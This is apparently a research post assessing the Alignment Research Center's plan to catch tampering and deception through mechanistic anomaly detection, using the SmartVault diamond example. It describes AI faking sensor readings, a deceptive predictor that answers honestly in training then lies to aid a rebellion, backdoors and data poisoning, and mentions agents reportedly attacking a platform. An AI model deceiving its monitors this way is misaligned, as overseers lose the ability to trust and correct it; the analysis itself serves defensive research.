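People and other AI systems are harder to describe than calculators. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. In a world full of agents, most short explanations appeal to somebody's goals in this way. But if the explanation of the SmartVault is that a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond, that explanation is equally true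 whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the footage.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recognized this risk early. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano contrasts two explanations of why a predictor forecasts that a diamond will stay where it is. The teleological explanation is that developers trained the predictor to match reality, where diamonds stay put. The mechanistic explanation refers only to the predictor's weights and inputs. A mechanistic explanation should always be possible, because the weights determine what the predictor does, whatever the purpose of its training.

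That works for a model whose weights developers have, but not for a burglar, a contractor or another company's AI. If the vault's AI hires people or builds a new AI to do part of the job, the explanation has to assume something about their goals. Christiano agrees that this is a limitation. An AI that builds another AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, just as people would be. ARC doesn't promise that all later systems will be aligned, but it would give AI researchers good techniques, as it would human researchers. This is a reasonable limit on ARC's goal, but an honest explanation of one model can still leave people exposed to risks from the work that model delegates.

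### Whether nature is trying to fool us

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) refuses to trust samples of a model's behavior, but it has to rely on samples of data, because nobody can work out from first principles, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. In its June 2026 overview, ARC justifies this difference by pointing out that gradient descent has heavily optimized the model to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimized nature in this way.

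The overview uses the simple case of an input that follows a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. To add some invented numbers, suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and a model misbehaves whenever the input is above 3. This happens 0.135% of the time. Developers who have 10,000 samples can use them in two ways:

- If they count how often the model misbehaves, their estimate will typically be off by about 27% of the true rate.
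- If they use the samples only to estimate the mean, and then calculate how much of the distribution is above 3, it will typically be off by about 3%.

The second method is much better, but only because the developers know the shape of the distribution. Suppose 1% of the inputs come from another source, with a mean of 4. The model now misbehaves nearly 1% of the time, but the second method gives about 0.15%, however many samples the developers collect. They could notice the mistake in this case, because they would expect about 15 of their 10,000 samples to be above 3 and would find about 98. If the other source produced no inputs until the model was in use, they could not detect the mistake from their samples.

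Ordinary human writing mostly fits ARC's premise, even though people lie. A developer who wants to know how often users send a chatbot fraudulent emails can count them in a sample, and the fraudsters' dishonesty doesn't distort the count. The premise fails when someone arranges the data so that its dangerous part is missing from the sample or looks harmless. The overview makes an exception for one version of this, data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples to influence what a model learns. An attacker can also wait until training is over. The thief in the SmartVault story does this if they look for a situation the vault's developers have never seen.

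Data written by other AI systems is a more general problem. Developers have optimized those systems to look good to people too, so ARC's reason for distrusting a model also applies to what other models write. A model can also influence its own future inputs, for example by leaving notes for later copies of itself. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asks whether the plan covers many agents that interact over a long time, as OpenAI's agents apparently did when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If developers have the weights of every agent, they could try to explain the whole group as one computation, but they can't do this for agents that belong to someone else.

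The premise is an empirical claim about where data comes from, and it becomes less safe to assume as AI systems produce more of the data. None of this shows that AI-written data would mislead ARC's estimates.

Even with honest data, developers still have to make a bet. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano acknowledges that ARC will have to describe the real world with learned hypotheses, and that these need to generalize well. For this reason, he considers it fair to count ARC's work as an example of understanding and shaping generalization. But ARC wants to separate learning about the data from analyzing the agent. It would bet that its description of the world stays accurate in new situations, but not that the agent will keep behaving as it did in training. This is a much better bet if the agent might be deceptive and the world isn't. However, the description would itself be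 a trained network, perhaps a very capable one, so developers would need a reason to trust it too.

### Success for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection was ARC's proposal for using explanations to catch tampering. The Alignment Research Center described it in 2022 as follows:

1. Collect situations in which the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is really there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it so often forecasts a diamond in these situations.
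3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, flag the plan.

Suppose the picture stays the same from frame to frame because the camera picks up light from an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but only because the robber built the fake to reflect light in the same way, so the explanation no longer applies. It would fail even for an atom-for-atom copy, because the atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances can't move them, and the swap is a huge disturbance that leaves everything looking the same.

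A real predictor may have many reasons to forecast a diamond, and a few training cases may involve tampering that nobody noticed. Developers therefore choose a number ε that they believe is larger than the share of training cases explained by bad reasons, such as tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases is "plausibly good", so if ε is 1%, the set must account for at least 99% of them. A new case passes only if *every* plausibly good set explains it.

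| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | Can a plausibly good set omit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% | No |
| The lock holds | 25% | No |
| A guard stops the thief | 4.5% | No |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.5% | Yes |

The detector flags a new case of tampering because the other three reasons cover 99.5% of the training cases. It needs no label showing which reason is bad. But if guards had stopped thieves in only 0.5% of the training cases, the detector would flag a new case of a guard stopping a thief too. The method also requires the reasons to be like separate terms in a sum. If any rule for picking out cases could count as a reason, some plausibly good set of reasons would always explain the new case.

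The more serious problem is that people often want AI to do something new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defense against the first thief is just as unusual as tampering. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's 2022 post, thinks that in the typical important case, we want something to happen for unusual reasons. Matolcsi imagines a robber with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so that the diamond drops back into place. He doubts that any detector would accept this and still reject tampering. He suspects that even a new type of drill might set off false alarms, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. He adds that this disagreement may not mean much when nobody has an algorithm to argue about.

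Christiano also hoped to use the detector against deceptive models. In his example, a predictor that aims to maximize the number of paperclips answers accurately in training only to survive, then later gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. The detector might tell the two sets of answers apart, because the training answers vary due to changes in the predictor's beliefs about the world, while the later ones vary due to changes in its strategy. Matolcsi objects that the predictor acts for the same reason throughout, to gain power in the long run. Both descriptions are accurate, and the proposal doesn't specify which one a detector should use.

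In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was devoting about a third of its research to this problem and was tentatively optimistic that good explanations would make it solvable. The 2026 overview acknowledges that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". An outside researcher's *MAD Agenda* proposes concrete mathematical conjectures and presents proving or refuting them as progress toward a solution. These conjectures may be useful, but none would settle whether ARC's detector is possible.

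Researchers have tested simpler detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports very good results on many tasks but not all, and the more mechanistic methods didn't consistently beat those that use only activations. The detectors worked better on whole batches of inputs, which is less useful if a single action could be catastrophic. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, which uses models trained to make systematic errors, also found that detectors distinguish anomalies well on some tasks but aren't reliable in general, and suggests that they may be good enough for low-stakes uses. None of these detectors used the kind of explanation ARC wants, so the results are little evidence about whether such an explanation would help.

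### Pointing to the diamond

An alarm that goes off whenever something unusual happens doesn't distinguish threats to what people want to protect from other unusual events. ARC would prefer to specify that the *diamond* must be safe, without having to define a diamond in the predictor's terms. Christiano suggests in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that the diamond's presence could be defined as whatever property produces certain patterns in what people observe.

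If a camera shows a diamond, the cause could be the diamond, the light it reflects or the fact that no thief came, and the image alone doesn't indicate which of these we mean. The 2022 proposal adds a pressure plate under the diamond. Both sensors give normal readings while the diamond is safe, and both readings change when someone takes it. If we trace the causes of the two readings backward, they first meet at the diamond.

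This lets the detector check more specifically why the two readings agree. In training, they are correlated because both depend on whether the diamond is there. If the diamond is safe in 90% of cases and both sensors are perfect, the covariance between the readings is 0.9 − 0.9² = 0.09. A clever new defense keeps both readings normal by keeping the diamond in place, so the usual explanation of the correlation still applies. A thief who fakes both readings has to interfere with each sensor separately, so the readings no longer agree because of the diamond. The training data must include some cases in which the diamond is missing, because otherwise the readings never vary and there is no correlation to explain.

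Matolcsi describes a related proposal based on the fact that half-finished tampering looks strange. If an AI honestly guards the diamond and someone deletes half of its actions, the thief may succeed, but the sensors will still agree with one another. If the AI was faking the readings, deleting half of its actions might leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty stand. He thinks this is clever, but he raises several problems:

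- An AI could hire someone to fake all the readings. Deleting half of its actions might then cancel the whole job instead of leaving it half-finished.
- Deleting parts of the *explanation* might avoid this, but nobody knows what should happen to the forecast if someone deletes a fact like "gravity is constant".
- If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, deleting half of the defense also makes the cameras disagree, so the detector would flag an honest AI. ARC accepted that this was a weakness and had no solution.

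A common cause can also be the wrong one. Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* points out that a mechanism labeled "diamond" might track real diamonds, pictures of diamonds, the habits of the people who labeled the data, or something that tends to occur alongside real diamonds. In the commenter's small test, a probe judged mathematical statements well in one format but did little better than chance on the same kind of statement in another. More varied sensors would rule out more of these alternatives, but a developer would still be betting that the remaining candidates agree in every situation that matters.

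### What a complete explanation leaves out

A more basic objection is that the information ARC needs may not be in the model. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it works for, their intentions and the effects of its actions. Following an instruction literally might be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the weights. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, we would need to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, whom the work affected and whether the employee could have asked.

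There are also many accurate ways to summarize a computation. One summary might keep what helps predict the output, and another what distinguishes the algorithms the model uses. The commenter argues that a complete explanation doesn't show which distinctions matter to people. It could help answer narrower questions, such as whether a system looked at data it shouldn't have or did something irreversible without asking, but people would have to choose those questions.

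Christiano doesn't seem to have replied to this objection directly, but he answered a related question about what ensures that an explanation keeps its intended meaning. He said that ARC is studying computations for now, because their meaning is exact, and would next study observable events that are still easy to define. He says the main "philosophically tangled part" is pointing to hidden properties, such as the diamond's presence. He has some thoughts about why this should work but says he is far from having a complete story.

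Christiano's other comments suggest how ARC could do without a complete account of what people want. Developers could ask what people would find if they shut down all the AI and ran a big investigation at the most damning moment. He thinks being able to answer such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants. This is a good partial reply to the objection, because the investigators would supply the judgment that is missing from the weights, but it doesn't help if the AI has changed what the investigators believe or care about.

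Like the ELK report, the Alignment Research Center's overview would leave hard questions about values to people's future selves. It would also require the AI to improve the world rather than just influence the user to think it had. The overview describes this as the most neglected part of ARC's plan and predicts that nobody will be able to test such methods for years.

The assumptions in this part of the plan are of very different kinds:

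| Assumption | Kind | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Everything computational in the model has a good explanation | Mathematical conjecture | Some of the model's behavior has to count as a brute fact |
| The simplest facts about the data don't include the model's good behavior | Empirical claim about how the data arose | A deceptive model's good behavior needs no further explanation |
| What developers learn about the data still holds later | Empirical bet | Estimates are wrong in new situations |
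| Nobody has arranged the data to mislead developers | Empirical claim about the world | The samples may contain no sign of danger |
| Agents outside the model keep the goals people expect | Empirical bet | The explanation misses harm that the model delegates |
| Someone can define and detect an unusual reason | Research gamble | ARC has no anomaly detector |
| Bad reasons are rarer than ε in training | Empirical claim about the training cases | The detector accepts tampering as normal |
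| The diamond is the common cause of the chosen observations | Partly philosophical, partly empirical | The AI protects something else |

Researchers could start testing the second assumption on small networks. They could train a network on examples that an earlier copy had filtered, plant a backdoor that never appears in the filtered data, and check whether the explanation still accounts for the network's good behavior mechanistically. If the explanation instead includes the good behavior as a fact about the data, preferring simple facts isn't enough to solve Matolcsi's problem.
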